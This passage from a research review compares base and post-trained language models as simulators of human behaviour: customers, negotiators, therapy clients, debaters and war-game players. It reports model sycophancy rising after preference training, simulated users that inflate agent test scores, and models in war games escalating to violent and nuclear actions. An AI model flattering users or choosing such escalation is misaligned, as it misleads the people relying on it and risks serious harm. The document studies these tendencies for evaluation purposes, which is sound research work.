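The method of asking doesn't explain everything, though. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, by Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), reads the probabilities of the possible choices in both kinds of model, and which kind predicts people better still depends on the task. They compared 120 pairs of models on 10,050 decisions that people made in bargaining, persuasion, negotiation and other repeated games. The base model's predictions correlated better with the human decisions in 213 of 235 usable comparisons, or about 10 wins for every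 loss. Giving both models an identical prompt reduced this to about 5 wins for every loss. Telling the models to play a selfish or an emotional person barely changed the ratio.

In games that people played only once, the post-trained models won 57 comparisons to 14, and in choices between two lotteries they won 62 to 28. The reversal even happened within bargaining games, where post-trained models led 61 to 32 in the first round and base models led 82 to 4 from the second round onwards.

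Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart conclude that post-training moves a model from describing what people do towards what people approve of or what theory recommends. In a one-off game, what people do is often close to what theory recommends. People's choices correlated at 0.62 with the game-theoretic solution, and post-trained models were nearer to that solution than their base models were. After a few rounds, people have grievances and reputations, and they retaliate. If the airline has already refused Dana twice, her reply to the third offer depends on those refusals, and a base model seems to follow that kind of history better than a post-trained one.

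Their measure, correlation, ignores the average level, which matters for tone shift. A model that accepts offers 20 percentage points too often in every situation would score as well as one with the right rate. So the base models' advantage must come from better predicting when people accept and refuse, and the correlation doesn't show whether they also get the overall rate right.

Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart's results on one-off games still conflict with those of Binz and colleagues, who found that post-training did harm in every field they examined, including economic games. Psych-201 includes the same collection of one-off games, so the difference may come from the scoring. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart looked at the share of people who made each choice and ignored how confident the model was. Binz and colleagues scored every person's choice, with the rest of that person's session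 as context, and penalised overconfidence. Scoring the same models both ways on those games would show whether this explains the conflict.

### What a base model costs

A base model needs a prompt whose natural continuation is the wanted answer. In the game study, the prompt ended with an unfinished line of computer-readable data, and base models put about 90% of their probability on valid choices. When the researchers replaced that line with a looser ending, the figure fell below 10%. Hu and colleagues ended their prompts with the opening bracket that comes before the answer letter, and even a model with half a billion parameters gave 98% of its probability to the listed options.

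Free text is messier. In Grief-Albert and colleagues' study, between 79% and 87% of the base models' interview answers were usable. If the unusable answers come more often from one kind of simulated person, discarding them also biases the result.

Over a long conversation, a base model may wander off the subject or lose track of what its character wanted. Kang and colleagues propose a *tandem model*, in which the base model writes several candidate messages and a post-trained model picks one but can't rewrite it. In dialogues about hotels, trains and similar bookings, they compared the order of moves such as asking, informing and confirming with the order real users followed. On sequences of three moves, the tandem's divergence from people was 0.28, compared with about 0.33 for base models and 0.32 to 0.39 for post-trained ones. Its wording was nearly as varied as a base model's.

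But those measures don't directly capture agreeableness. Best-of-N selection also picks the best of several candidates, and it increased sycophancy when the scoring model gave sycophantic replies higher scores. If the post-trained model keeps choosing Dana's politest reply, the tone shift will come back, so the instructions should ask it to choose the most plausible message instead of the best one.

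Base models also produce abusive or otherwise harmful text more readily. That may be realistic in a simulated complaint, but it needs handling if real people will read the output.

The biggest drawback of choosing a base model is that the leading laboratories don't release theirs. All 120 pairs in the game study have public weights, and the best predictor on Psych-201 was the base version of Qwen2.5 72B, because the latest Qwen generations have no public base of that size. In practice, a researcher usually chooses between a mid-sized public base and a much stronger post-trained system, rather than between two versions of the same model. None of the three comparisons shows whether the public base or the stronger system would play Dana better.

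The stronger system is the safer choice for estimation, but for emulation there are signs that strength alone doesn't restore the lost spread. *BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models, including Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6, on economic games, personality surveys and other tasks. Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro stood out on the leaderboards, but general-purpose models tended to underestimate how much people differ. They predicted the average more accurately than models trained specially on behavioural data, which kept more of the variety.

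### Which model for which task

The table gives a starting point for each kind of simulation. "Post-trained" means the strongest such model available.

| Task | Start with | How to get the answer | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage of a population giving each answer | Post-trained | Ask for all the percentages at once | Too little disagreement on divisive questions |
| Many individual answers in free text | Base | Have it continue an interview, at least 100 times per question | Unusable answers |
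| Size of the difference between two groups | Neither, without human data | Compare both kinds of model with a real survey | Base models shrink differences, post-trained models exaggerate them |
| A known person's next response | Base | Read the probabilities after a record of earlier responses | Age, gender and similar details add little |
| One-off choices, or the first move in a game | Post-trained | Read the probability of each option | The overall rate may be wrong even if the pattern is right |
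| Later moves in a negotiation or repeated game | Base | Give a structured record that stops just before the choice | Loosely worded prompts fail |
| Conversation as a customer or client | Base, or a tandem | Have it continue the transcript | Drifting off task, or a selector that prefers polite replies |
| Views that most people disapprove of | Unsettled | Test both kinds of model against human data | The best post-trained models can do worse than an even guess |

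The evidence is strongest for the first two rows, because it comes from several studies of different questions. The row on one-off choices depends mainly on the game study, and the Psych-201 results are evidence against it. The row on conversation needs the most testing in the reader's own application, because a survey answer or a move in a game gives little evidence of how a simulated customer will talk.

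Asking the model to reason first is unlikely to help with percentages. On SimBench, step-by-step reasoning lowered GPT-4.1's score from 34.6 to 33.1 and left DeepSeek-V3's almost unchanged. Hu and colleagues suspect that deliberation makes the answers more rational than people's quick judgements. *Beyond Averages* (2026), which compares simulated and real survey answers about purchases, found that prompting for explicit reasoning made the simulated distributions match the real ones less closely across model families.

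Whichever model a researcher picks, its accuracy on individuals and its match to the population need separate checks, because improving one can worsen the other. In the voucher example, 60% of passengers refuse. A model that can't tell who will refuse can get 60% of individuals right by having everyone refuse. If it instead reproduces the 60/40 split at random, it matches the population exactly but gets only 52% of individuals right (0.6² + 0.4²). *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) reports this kind of conflict in real data from 340 American respondents, two survey questions, three models and six prompts. It also recommends keeping the human answers used to choose a prompt separate from those used to judge the result, since a prompt chosen because it did well on one set of people will look better on that set than on others.

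## Testing simulated customers for excess politeness and cooperation

When developers test an AI agent on simulated customers, how polite and cooperative the customers are can change its score. A customer who gives every detail in the first message leaves the agent nothing to ask for. One who thanks the agent for a wrong booking hides the mistake, and one who never gives up allows it as many attempts as it needs. Questionnaire answers poorly predict how a simulated person will talk, so testers have to look at conversations.

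Detecting excess politeness requires comparing how often simulated and real customers use polite phrases, because each message can seem realistic on its own. For *AppWorld-UL* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use software tools, reviewers checked whether a person would have answered as the simulator did. They rejected only 4 of 312 replies and took this as a sign that the simulator was reliable. But this check can miss excess politeness, since a real customer might well write "Thank you so much for your help". The phrase becomes unrealistic when half of all messages contain something like it.

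### People and simulators on the same tasks

A better test keeps the tasks and the agent fixed and changes only the customer. Real people hold one set of conversations with the agent, and the simulator holds another. The tester then compares the customers' wording, how early they give information, how they react to errors, and how often the agent succeeds.

Zhou and colleagues ran this test on τ-bench's 165 airline and retail tasks. They recruited 451 people in the United States to play the customer, following a written instruction, and talk to an agent running on GPT-5.2. Three separate groups each covered all the tasks. Thirty-one simulators then did the same tasks with the same agent, and software recorded features of the customers' messages, such as whether they contained "please", "thanks" or "sorry". The last column of the table gives a similarity score, explained below, on which 100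 is a perfect match.

| Share of customer messages that | People | GPT-4o | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| contain a politeness marker | 15.3% | 49.0% | 47.6 |
| have three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% | 6.7 |
| express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% | 66.7 |
| change strategy ("let's try … instead") | 8.4% | 19.1% | 61.1 |

In one retail task, the customer wants to return an air purifier. When the agent asked for a name and ZIP code, the person playing the customer typed "Daiki Johnson 80273". GPT-4o, playing the same customer, gave these details in a full sentence, added that it unfortunately couldn't remember the order number, and later thanked the agent for handling everything. It finished in three turns, while the person took eight. In an airline task where the agent had the wrong reservation, the person wrote "Wrong reservation" twice. GPT-4o apologised for being unsure which reservation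 it meant, and told the agent to go ahead and add three bags to a reservation for a different route.

Simulators also tend to give too much information at once. *TRACER* (2026), a study of customer-service dialogues, found information overload rates of 78% to 87% in simulators built on Gemini and Doubao models.

Counting words is a crude method. Zhou and colleagues counted changes of strategy in every message, including those that didn't follow an error, so we can't tell from the figure whether GPT-4o changed course because the agent had failed. However, the difference in formality doesn't depend on word lists, because a separate classifier rated 70% of a simulator's turns as formal, compared with 52% of people's.

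### What the index measures

Zhou and colleagues combine their measurements in the User-Sim Index, which runs from 0 to 100. For each feature of the messages, they calculate a Dice score from the simulator's rate M and the human rate H:

Dice = 100 × 2 × min(M, H) / (M + H)

For GPT-4o's politeness, this is 100 × 2 × 15.3 / (49.0 + 15.3) = 47.6. The score ignores the direction of the error, so a simulator that was polite in only 4.8% of its messages would also get 47.6. It also compares only overall rates, so it can detect tone shift but not loss of spread. For example, if half of real customers were polite in 30% of their messages and the other half never were, a simulator that was polite in 15% of its messages in every conversation would score 100, although it resembled neither kind of customer.

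The team averages the Dice scores within four components: communication style, information, clarification and reaction to errors. A fifth component compares the ratings that simulators and people give the agent afterwards. The sixth is 100 minus the average gap, in percentage points, between the agent's success rates with simulated and human customers, calculated across five levels of task difficulty. The index is the mean of all six. For DeepSeek V3.1, the best simulator, it is

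(45.1 + 86.6 + 74.5 + 87.6 + 74.3 + 88.1) / 6 = 76.0

The groups of people scored 92.7 when the team compared them with one another in the same way. DeepSeek's weakest component was communication style, at 45.1, compared with 87.4 for people. GPT-4o scored 31.5 on style but 71.2 overall.

Politeness is one of eight measures in one of six components, so it makes up about 2% of the index. If GPT-4o had matched people's politeness exactly, its total would have been only 1.1 points higher. The politeness rate itself is therefore a better test for excess politeness than the index total.

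The weighting also helps to explain why the index fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on 50 tasks when Zhou and colleagues gave GPT-5 mini a persona prompt based on their findings. They instructed the model to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, push back and show frustration after errors. Polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% that people produced on those tasks. But messages expressing uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, compared with 6% for people. Emotional messages, which had matched the human rate of 1.3%, fell to 0.7% despite the instruction to show frustration.

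Under the Dice formula, the politeness score rose about 16 points and the emotion score fell 30. Emotion is one of three measures in its component, so each emotion point counts more than twice as much toward the total as a politeness point. The change in emotion therefore outweighed the change in politeness, even though it affected less than 1% of messages and the politeness change affected 16%. But the weighting can't explain the whole decline, because the average gap in the agent's success rate also widened, from 18 percentage points to 29.

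### Inflated scores for the agent

With people, the agent succeeded on 63.6% of the tasks. It did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, and succeeded on 77.8% with the most favourable one. A developer who relied on that simulator would expect about 22 failures in every 100 conversations, but see about 36 with people.

The agent did worse than the human baseline with the four simulators specially trained to play users or sound human. These scored only 46.9 to 67.2 on the index, and Zhou and colleagues attribute the agent's failures to the simulators' trouble with complex instructions. UserLM-8B, which its developers trained on real users' messages, sometimes opened by introducing itself as a customer-service agent. Small size doesn't fully explain the low scores, because the ordinary Qwen2.5 7B scored 69.5 and HumanLike-7B, a further-trained version of it, only 59.8. (Newer simulators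 of this kind exist, such as the UserLM-2.0 of *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026).)

A simulator that makes the agent fail more often isn't necessarily more realistic, and neither is one that reproduces the agent's success rate with human customers. The agent can succeed equally often with two customers while facing quite different difficulties. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the customer, the agent's success rate differed from its rate with people by an average of 8.1 percentage points, as small as the gap between the groups of people. But Claude's communication style scored only 26.4.

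Simulators also rate the agent generously. GPT-5.1 rated the agent's human-likeness 1.11 points higher than people did, on a scale only two points wide, although it was slightly stricter about whether the task had succeeded. People judged the agent successful in 70.6% of the conversations that τ-bench's automatic check had marked as failures, so that check does not measure customers' satisfaction either.

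Testing an agent for sycophancy is also difficult because the agent may react differently to flattery from simulated users. *PRISM-X* (2026) found that a model's next reply tended to become more sycophantic when a real user became more sycophantic, but less sycophantic when a simulated user did. A test with simulated users could therefore miss how flattery builds up in real conversations.

### Differences between groups of customers

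The politeness gap also appears with a different agent and more varied participants. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o as both agent and simulator on 18 of τ-bench's retail tasks, and recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Simulated customers used politeness markers in 39.2% of their turns, compared with 19.9% for people, and asked questions in 18.8%, compared with 9.8%. Average message length was similar, so a simulator can be too polite without being too wordy. *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) reports politeness rates of 50% for its default simulator, 15% for people, and 14% for the simulator with evolved personas.

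Every group of people was much less polite than the simulator. Their politeness ranged from 24.0% among speakers of African American Vernacular English aged 55 and over down to 15.6% among speakers of Standard American English aged 18 to 34.

The groups differed more in how often the agent succeeded in helping them. It succeeded in 50.6% of conversations with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among those aged 55 and over, the figures were 52.1% and 33.4%. The Standard American English speakers were white and the African American Vernacular English speakers were Black, so the study can't separate dialect from other differences between the groups. The overall gap remained after adjustment for age, education and experience with AI. Differences between the three other countries and the American groups of the same age were smaller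 and not statistically significant.

The agent succeeded 50% of the time with simulated customers, which is close to its success rate with one American group but far above its rate with the other. Politeness can't explain the difference between the groups, because they used politeness markers in almost the same share of turns, 19.1% and 19.7%. Making a simulator less polite therefore wouldn't be enough to make it represent both groups.

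A simulation can also match the overall success rate while making large errors on individual tasks. American participants succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks where simulated customers had failed in all five runs, and only 39.0% of the time on tasks where simulated customers had succeeded in three of five. Chance probably contributed to the first result. An agent that completes a task 20% of the time has a 33% chance of failing it five times in a row, so some of the tasks that simulated customers failed every time would have looked easier if the team had repeated the simulation.

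The same problem affects Seshadri and colleagues' comparison of a politer simulator with a less polite one. They told GPT-4o to use words such as "please" and "sorry" at most once or twice in a conversation. The agent's success rate fell from 50.0% to 46.7%, a difference of three conversations in 90. Eleven of the 18 tasks moved to a different difficulty level, but many could have moved by chance even if the prompt had stayed the same. An agent with a true success rate of 60% on a task would succeed in exactly three of five attempts only 35% of the time.

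With the new prompt, the average gap between simulated and human success rates narrowed by 4.9 percentage points for speakers of African American Vernacular English, 6.2 for Indian participants and 4.2 for Kenyan participants. It widened by 2.4 points for speakers of Standard American English and 1.0 for Nigerian participants. These results are the most direct evidence here on whether politeness itself changes an agent's score, but they are too weak to settle the question. The inflated success rates in the study by Zhou and colleagues might result more from simulators giving complete information than from their politeness.

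Simulators can also mislead developers about why an agent fails. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with real ones, and judged who was responsible for each failure. The agent alone was at fault in 48.9% of the simulated failures but only 24.5% of the human ones. Real customers usually caused the failure themselves, often through a misunderstanding or an ambiguous request. A developer who studied only the simulated failures would focus on correcting the agent's execution and might never teach it to deal with a confused customer.

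The choice of simulator affects an agent's measured success rate even in tests without human customers. Across all 115 retail tasks, the same agent succeeded 67.0% of the time with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5. If two companies tested identical agents with different simulators, one agent could look much better than the other.

### Customers with real complaints

The people in both studies were playing a role and had no refund of their own to lose. Zhou and colleagues also kept only the conversations that passed an automatic check of effort and role-playing. Real customers may well be less patient, in which case these studies understate how unrealistic the simulators are.

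*Towards Real-world Human Behavior Simulation* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using records from Kuaishou, a Chinese video and shopping platform. Its benchmark, OmniBehavior, covers 200 people's viewing, shopping and conversations with customer service over three months. A model receives a user's history and current situation, and has to predict what the user does or writes next.

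In the customer-service conversations, real users often expressed strong negative emotion, while the models' messages were mostly neutral or positive. Chen, Xu and colleagues call this a "Utopian" tendency. The models also used more politeness markers and hedging, and more often avoided blaming the other party. Their frequent expressions included "Could you" and "May I ask", while common terms among real users included "Refund", "Fake", "Broken" and "Hurry up". The team had already removed content flagged as harmful, such as hate speech, so the original conversations may have been angrier.

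The models were too positive in their actions as well as their words. Real users took a positive action, such as a like or a purchase, in response to under 10% of what they saw, and the models greatly overestimated this rate.

The simulated users were also too alike. The team divided the variation in one user's behaviour over time by the variation between users. This ratio was 0.29 for real people and 0.7 to 0.87 for simulated ones, so two simulated users differed little more than one simulated user did from day to day. The ratio is a useful check because it measures how much users differ from one another, which the politeness score does not.

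*Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) compared simulators with real purchase outcomes and found that the simulated customers did not become less willing to buy in the cases where real customers did. It argues that this, rather than general niceness, is the simulators' main fault. A company can't correct the error by subtracting a fixed amount from every simulated customer's willingness to buy, because the error is concentrated among people who are about to leave, whom the company most needs to identify.

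Current models also have trouble predicting when a user will give up. In *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (Jeong, Lee and colleagues, 2026), models read real conversations with chatbots and predicted the turn at which the user would stop. GPT-5.4 was right in 3.9% of the conversations and Gemini 3 Flash in 10.7%.

### Did preference training cause the politeness?

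Chen, Xu and colleagues attribute the Utopian tendency to alignment, but they didn't test a base model. Most other comparisons of simulators with people don't include one either. These studies show a large difference in tone between tuned models and people, but not which stage of training produced it. A base model playing the same customer might also be too polite, for example if the customer-service dialogues in its training text were more courteous than real ones. The example replies used in SFT could also have made the model too polite before preference training began.

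*Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) comes closer to a matched test. It reports that simulators trained from base models generally resemble real users more than those trained from instruction-tuned versions. But instruction tuning can include several stages, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of preference training.

Jeong and colleagues looked for the cause inside a tuned model, Qwen 3.5 9B. They had it reflect on the same 720 conversations, first as the user and then as the assistant, and subtracted its average internal activations in one role from those in the other. This gave a direction that pointed away from traits such as "accommodating" and "cooperative". When they shifted the model's activations along this direction, its requests became shorter and more casual. Without this intervention, the model's activity along the direction weakened as a conversation went on, so testers should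 compare late messages as well as early ones.

These results support the idea that an assistant's habits interfere with playing a user, but they can't show where the habits came from, because a base model trained on many conversations might contain a similar direction. The push was also imprecise. When the model played a struggling mathematics student, a strong push raised its rate of misunderstandings from 3.6% to 18.9%, close to real students' 21.5%, but it also raised the rate of mistakes to 24.7%, well above their 9.7%.

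*Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (Murthy, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to measuring politeness during preference training. In the test, someone asks a speaker for an opinion of, say, a cake. The model knows how many stars the speaker would really give it and chooses among eight descriptions, some indirect, such as "not amazing". The researchers use many such choices to estimate how much weight the model gives to being informative, being kind, and appearing informative or kind.

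The researchers trained versions of Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on two preference datasets, using either DPO or reinforcement learning. Training on HH-RLHF led the models to put more weight on kindness than training on UltraFeedback, a synthetic dataset designed to reward truthfulness and following instructions. The largest changes came in the first quarter of training. The choice of preference data can therefore affect this kind of tact, although the starting model seemed to matter more than either the dataset or the training method. Both starting models were already instruction-tuned, and the researchers gave them another round of SFT before the preference training, so the experiment can't show how polite the base models were. Tact about a friend's cake also may not predict how a model complains to an airline.

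It is clearer which training stages increase agreement and reduce the spread of answers. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) finds that sycophantic agreement more than doubled after DPO in OLMo 3 7B. In the larger OLMo 3.1 32B, *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) finds that a user's stated opinion raised agreement by 19 points before DPO and 42 after it. The 32B model's answers narrowed earlier, during SFT. *The One-Word Census* (2026) gave the model's checkpoints 96 short prompts and compared their answers with those of 105 other models. The base model gave the most popular answer 23% of the time and the SFT version 54%, with little change afterwards. Part of that increase may come from the model learning to answer questions at all.

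Even the rise in agreement at DPO doesn't show that human raters caused it. For many of OLMo 3's preference pairs, the developers simply used a large model's reply as the winner and a much smaller model's reply as the loser. Training on those pairs alone produced more sycophantic agreement than training on pairs judged by a GPT model.

Politeness may have developed at the same training stage as agreement or narrowing, or at a different stage from both. To find out, researchers could have every OLMo 3 checkpoint play the same customers and count the politeness markers. The base version would need examples to follow, but it might copy their courtesy. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) checks for a similar problem by giving base models three worked examples, once with the original formatting and once without, in case they copy the format as well as the content.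 Each OLMo 3 checkpoint should likewise see polite example customers in one run and blunt ones in another. If politeness rises mainly between SFT and DPO in both runs, preference training is the likely cause in that model. If it rises mainly between the base model and SFT, the example replies used in SFT are the more likely source.

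## Testing whether a model can sustain conflict, hostility and resistance

A simulated customer can be too soft in its wording, its decisions, or both. Suppose the airline offers Dana a voucher in place of her refund. She might refuse politely: "Thank you for looking into this. I've asked my bank to reverse the charge." Or she might accept rudely: "This is a disgrace. Fine, send the voucher."

Researchers often say that tuned models de-escalate, without specifying whether they mean that the models write more courteously or make less aggressive choices. A model that writes courteously can still make aggressive choices, and tuned models have often done so in war games.

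### A quarrel over a basketball jersey

*Evaluating Behavioral Alignment in Conflict Dialogue* (Kwon, Shrestha and colleagues, 2025) compared people and models in the same dispute. A buyer has paid $75 for a Kobe Bryant jersey for a terminally ill nephew and complains that the wrong one arrived. The seller insists that the listing was accurate. Each has posted a damaging review of the other, and they have to settle the refund, the reviews and the apologies, or walk away.

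The human data came from 248 conversations between people playing the two roles. For each of four models, the team ran 250 conversations between two copies of the model, giving each copy a personality and priorities drawn to match the human participants'. A classifier scored every message for anger from 0 to 1. Each model's anger figure below is the human average plus the reported gap for that model.

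| | People | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1 mini | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walked away | 13% | 22% | 18% | 0% | 53% |
| Average number of rounds | 5.5 | 6.6 | 8.3 | 7.3 | 11.6 |
| Average anger | 0.29 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.65 | 0.50 |

Claude never walked away, but it had the highest anger score. Gemini's pairs walked away four times as often as people did. These results don't fit the idea that tuned models simply de-escalate, because they would then show little anger and rarely walk away.

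A high anger score may reflect a clearly stated grievance more than hostility, and models state grievances in full sentences. In one conversation between two copies of Claude, the classifier gave 0.87 to a message in which the buyer wrote "I appreciate you offering to remove your review" and asked the seller to please apologise. It gave only 0.15 to a message in which the seller refused both an apology and a refund.

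Kwon and colleagues also compared how anger rose and fell during conversations, by stretching or compressing two curves in time and then measuring the distance between them. The average distance was 0.86 between the curves of two human pairs, about 1.05 between GPT-4.1's curves and people's, and about 1.33 between GPT-4.1 mini's and people's. The models' conversations also resembled one another more than the human ones did, but they were not calmer.

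GPT-4.1 labelled each speaker's strategies, such as making a threat, citing a rule, explaining a need or conceding. Its labels were 81% accurate on a sample that people had checked. Claude's mix of strategies was by far the closest to people's, including its use of threats and accusations. But when the team counted words associated with these strategies, Claude was the furthest from people, so a model can evidently use human-like strategies without wording them as people would.

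The study didn't include base models, and the people were acting, with no sick nephew and no $75 at stake.

### Villains who shout

Some conflicts depend more on deceit than on anger. *Too Good to be Bad* (Yi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can play characters who lie and scheme. The researchers took 800 characters from fiction, 200 at each of four moral levels, and told each model it was an expert actor playing the part. A judge model then deducted points for anything out of character and added a small bonus for length.

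| Moral level | Average score |
|---|---|
| Moral paragons, such as Jean Valjean | 3.21 |
| Flawed but good | 3.14 |
| Egoists | 2.71 |
| Villains, such as Joffrey Baratheon | 2.62 |

Most of the drop in scores comes between flawed-but-good characters and egoists. Villains scored only 0.09 lower than egoists, so the models seem to start struggling when a character is selfish, even if the character isn't cruel.

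Among villains' negative traits, the highest average penalties were for hypocrisy (3.55), deceit (3.54) and selfishness (3.52), followed by suspicion and paranoia (3.47 each). The penalty for cruelty was 3.33. These differences are small, and loyalty, a positive trait, drew similar penalties. Loyal villains lost 3.74 points, more than deceitful ones, and loyal paragons lost 3.43, slightly more than manipulative villains. The scores by moral level are therefore better evidence than the scores by trait that models struggle with bad characters.

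Models often failed by making characters too openly hostile. In one scene from a fantasy novel, Maeve, a queen who relies on charm and deception, tries to talk her way into the tower of Erawan, a paranoid king. Claude Opus 4.1 turned this into a shouting match with insults and shoving, and the judge deducted 16 points. GLM-4.6, the best model at playing villains, had the two smile while probing each other and lost 8 points. Yi and colleagues suggest that safety training penalises deceptive language more heavily than plain aggression.

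Some individual characters fit this explanation. Models lost only 1.29 points on average when playing Francis Begbie, the violent and impulsive man in *Trainspotting*, compared with 3.84 for the scheming Roger of Conté in *Alanna: The First Adventure*. But the villain models played worst, John Beecham in *The Alienist*, is also violent, as well as paranoid and withdrawn. If the pattern carries over to customer service, a model may be better at playing a Dana who shouts than one who calmly lies about what the agent promised her. A company would need the lying Dana to test whether its agent can resist fraud.

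Yi and colleagues attribute the decline to safety training and point to the Claude models, which ranked between 10th and 16th of 18 on villains despite high general rankings. However, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen3-Max took the last two places. The benchmark doesn't compare the models with base models or human actors, and villains who conceal their aims may be harder for anyone to write. Letting models reason before they answered didn't help, as they scored 2.57 on villains with reasoning and 2.59 without.

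### Clients who resist a counsellor

Therapy clients usually resist more quietly than customers do. *Scaffolding Empathy* (Steenstra, Nouraei and Bickmore, 2025) presents SimPatient, a system in which counsellors practise motivational interviewing with a simulated patient who misuses alcohol. The counsellor draws out the patient's own reasons for changing and tries to soften the patient's arguments for carrying on as before, so trainees can't practise the second skill unless the simulated patient makes such arguments.

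Steenstra and colleagues, citing earlier research, warn that models trained with RLHF tend to be agreeable and comply with requests, which makes resistant or deceptive patients hard to simulate. PatientAct's developers had a similar complaint.

Telling the model to resist can produce the opposite fault, where it plays a patient who pleasantly declines every suggestion, however well the counsellor listens. A real patient's resistance depends on what the counsellor does. SimPatient tries to reproduce this by tracking four aspects of the patient's state: control over thoughts and drinking, confidence in resisting cravings, awareness of the problem, and attraction to alcohol and its cues. These can change each time the counsellor speaks.

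A developer could test a simulated patient with two scripted counsellors, one who listens carefully and one who lectures. A patient who opens up equally to both is too compliant, and one who refuses both is resisting mechanically. The same test works whether the resistance comes from a prompt, a tracked state or further training, as in the simulated client ResistClient. Actors playing the same patient could show how much the patient's responses to the two counsellors should differ.

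### Partisans who change their minds

In a simulated debate, a model can fail to sustain disagreement by changing its opinion. For *Systematic Biases in LLM Simulations of Debates*, Taubenfeld and colleagues (2024) had models argue as American partisans. The partisans drifted towards the view the model expressed when it wasn't assigned a party. When the researchers trained the model further to change its own view, the partisans drifted towards the new one.

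This drift toward the model's own view is different from de-escalation. Both sides will seem to compromise if the model's view lies between theirs, but only one will seem to give way if the model's view is close to the other's. Researchers who see opinions converge should therefore ask the model the same question without a persona, to check whether the debate has just arrived at the model's default answer.

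The DEBATE benchmark (2025) lets researchers compare simulated people with real ones. It contains real group discussions of controversial topics, in which participants posted messages and also reported their private opinions. The private reports matter because people can be gracious in a discussion without changing their minds. A simulation that reproduced only the messages might get the tone right but still be wrong about how many people the discussion persuaded.

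### Early war games

In most war games, models choose from a list of actions, so researchers can measure aggression without judging tone. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues had one model play eight fictional nations for 14 simulated days. Each nation could choose from 27 actions, ranging from peace talks to nuclear attack. The escalation score fell by 2 for each de-escalating action and rose by 28 for each violent one and 60 for each nuclear one.

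All five models escalated at first, even in a neutral scenario that began without an attack. None showed statistically significant de-escalation over the two weeks. The table gives the results for the neutral scenario, with violent and nuclear actions as shares of all actions.

| Model | Violent, non-nuclear | Nuclear | Average escalation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2.0 | 0.03% | 0% | 4.8 |
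| Llama 2 Chat | 2.58% | 0.20% | 4.4 |
| GPT-4 | 0% | 0% | 9.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | 2.00% | 0.21% | 20.9 |
| GPT-4-Base | 5.65% | 7.08% | 19.1 |

Rivera and colleagues reported GPT-4-Base's results separately because the model had no RLHF or instruction training. Developers don't deploy such models in products, and the researchers expected this one to answer less precisely and with less care for safety. It once justified a nuclear attack with the words "We have it! Let's use it."

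The difference between GPT-4-Base and GPT-4 is the strongest evidence from these games that post-training reduces violent choices. It doesn't isolate the effect of preference-based fine-tuning, because GPT-4 had other training too. The base model could also take in less text at once, so the team left out its record of past actions. Some of its nuclear attacks may have been closer to random choice than to hostility, since picking at random from 27 actions would select each one 3.7% of the time.

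GPT-3.5 had a slightly higher average score than the base model, even though it launched far fewer nuclear attacks. It took about twice as many actions, and many of them were smaller provocations that added up. Because the average doesn't show this difference, researchers interested in catastrophic choices should count those choices separately.

Rivera and colleagues had no human players, but Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) recruited 214 national security experts for *Human vs. Machine*. The experts played in 48 teams, advising the US president in a fictional crisis with China near Taiwan. Over two moves, the teams chose from 21 actions ranging from diplomacy to military strikes. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o each simulated whole teams, writing the players' discussion and then their decisions.

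Overall, the simulated teams chose much as the experts did. GPT-3.5 showed no significant difference from the experts in how often it chose 16 of the 21 actions. This was true of only 10 actions for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. On the first move, all three models were more likely than the experts to favour holding fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more willing to use a new AI weapon for automated targeting.

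The simulated players gave short statements and rarely disagreed, even when the prompt told them to, which Lamparth and colleagues call "farcical harmony". Yet longer discussions led to more aggressive decisions, bringing GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 closer to the experts' level of aggression and tending to push GPT-4o above it. The players therefore talked agreeably while choosing aggressive actions, although they were agreeing with teammates and acting against an opponent.

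The models also stayed restrained less often. After a de-escalating first move, the human teams made an aggressive second move 65% of the time, compared with 73% for GPT-4, 85% for GPT-3.5 and 86% for GPT-4o. The margin of error on the human figure is about 50% to 78%, so GPT-4 may not differ from people.

Describing every player as a "strict pacifist" or an "aggressive sociopath" made no statistically significant difference to any model's choices, which is the most worrying result for anyone who relies on persona prompts. A single model wrote all six players in a team, which may have made them less distinct.

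*Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) shows that a user can easily change a model's level of aggression. Elbaum and Panter reran the neutral scenario from Rivera and colleagues' game with the small model Mistral 7B, whose average escalation score was 6.37. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.01 cut this score by 48%, and asking the model to write down de-escalation strategies before acting cut it by 57%. That request added fewer than 50 words to a prompt of about 1,800, and it eliminated nuclear attacks, which were already rare.

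Elbaum and Panter chose Mistral 7B as a hard test, expecting its limited safety training to make it more escalatory than the models in the original study. But its starting average on the same scoring system was below GPT-4's 9.8. They also aimed to make models safer advisers, and a lower score isn't necessarily more realistic. Lowering the temperature narrowed the range of scores across simulations from about 1–12 to 1–5. That would be a fault in a simulation of real governments if their behavior varied more.

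### War games with newer models

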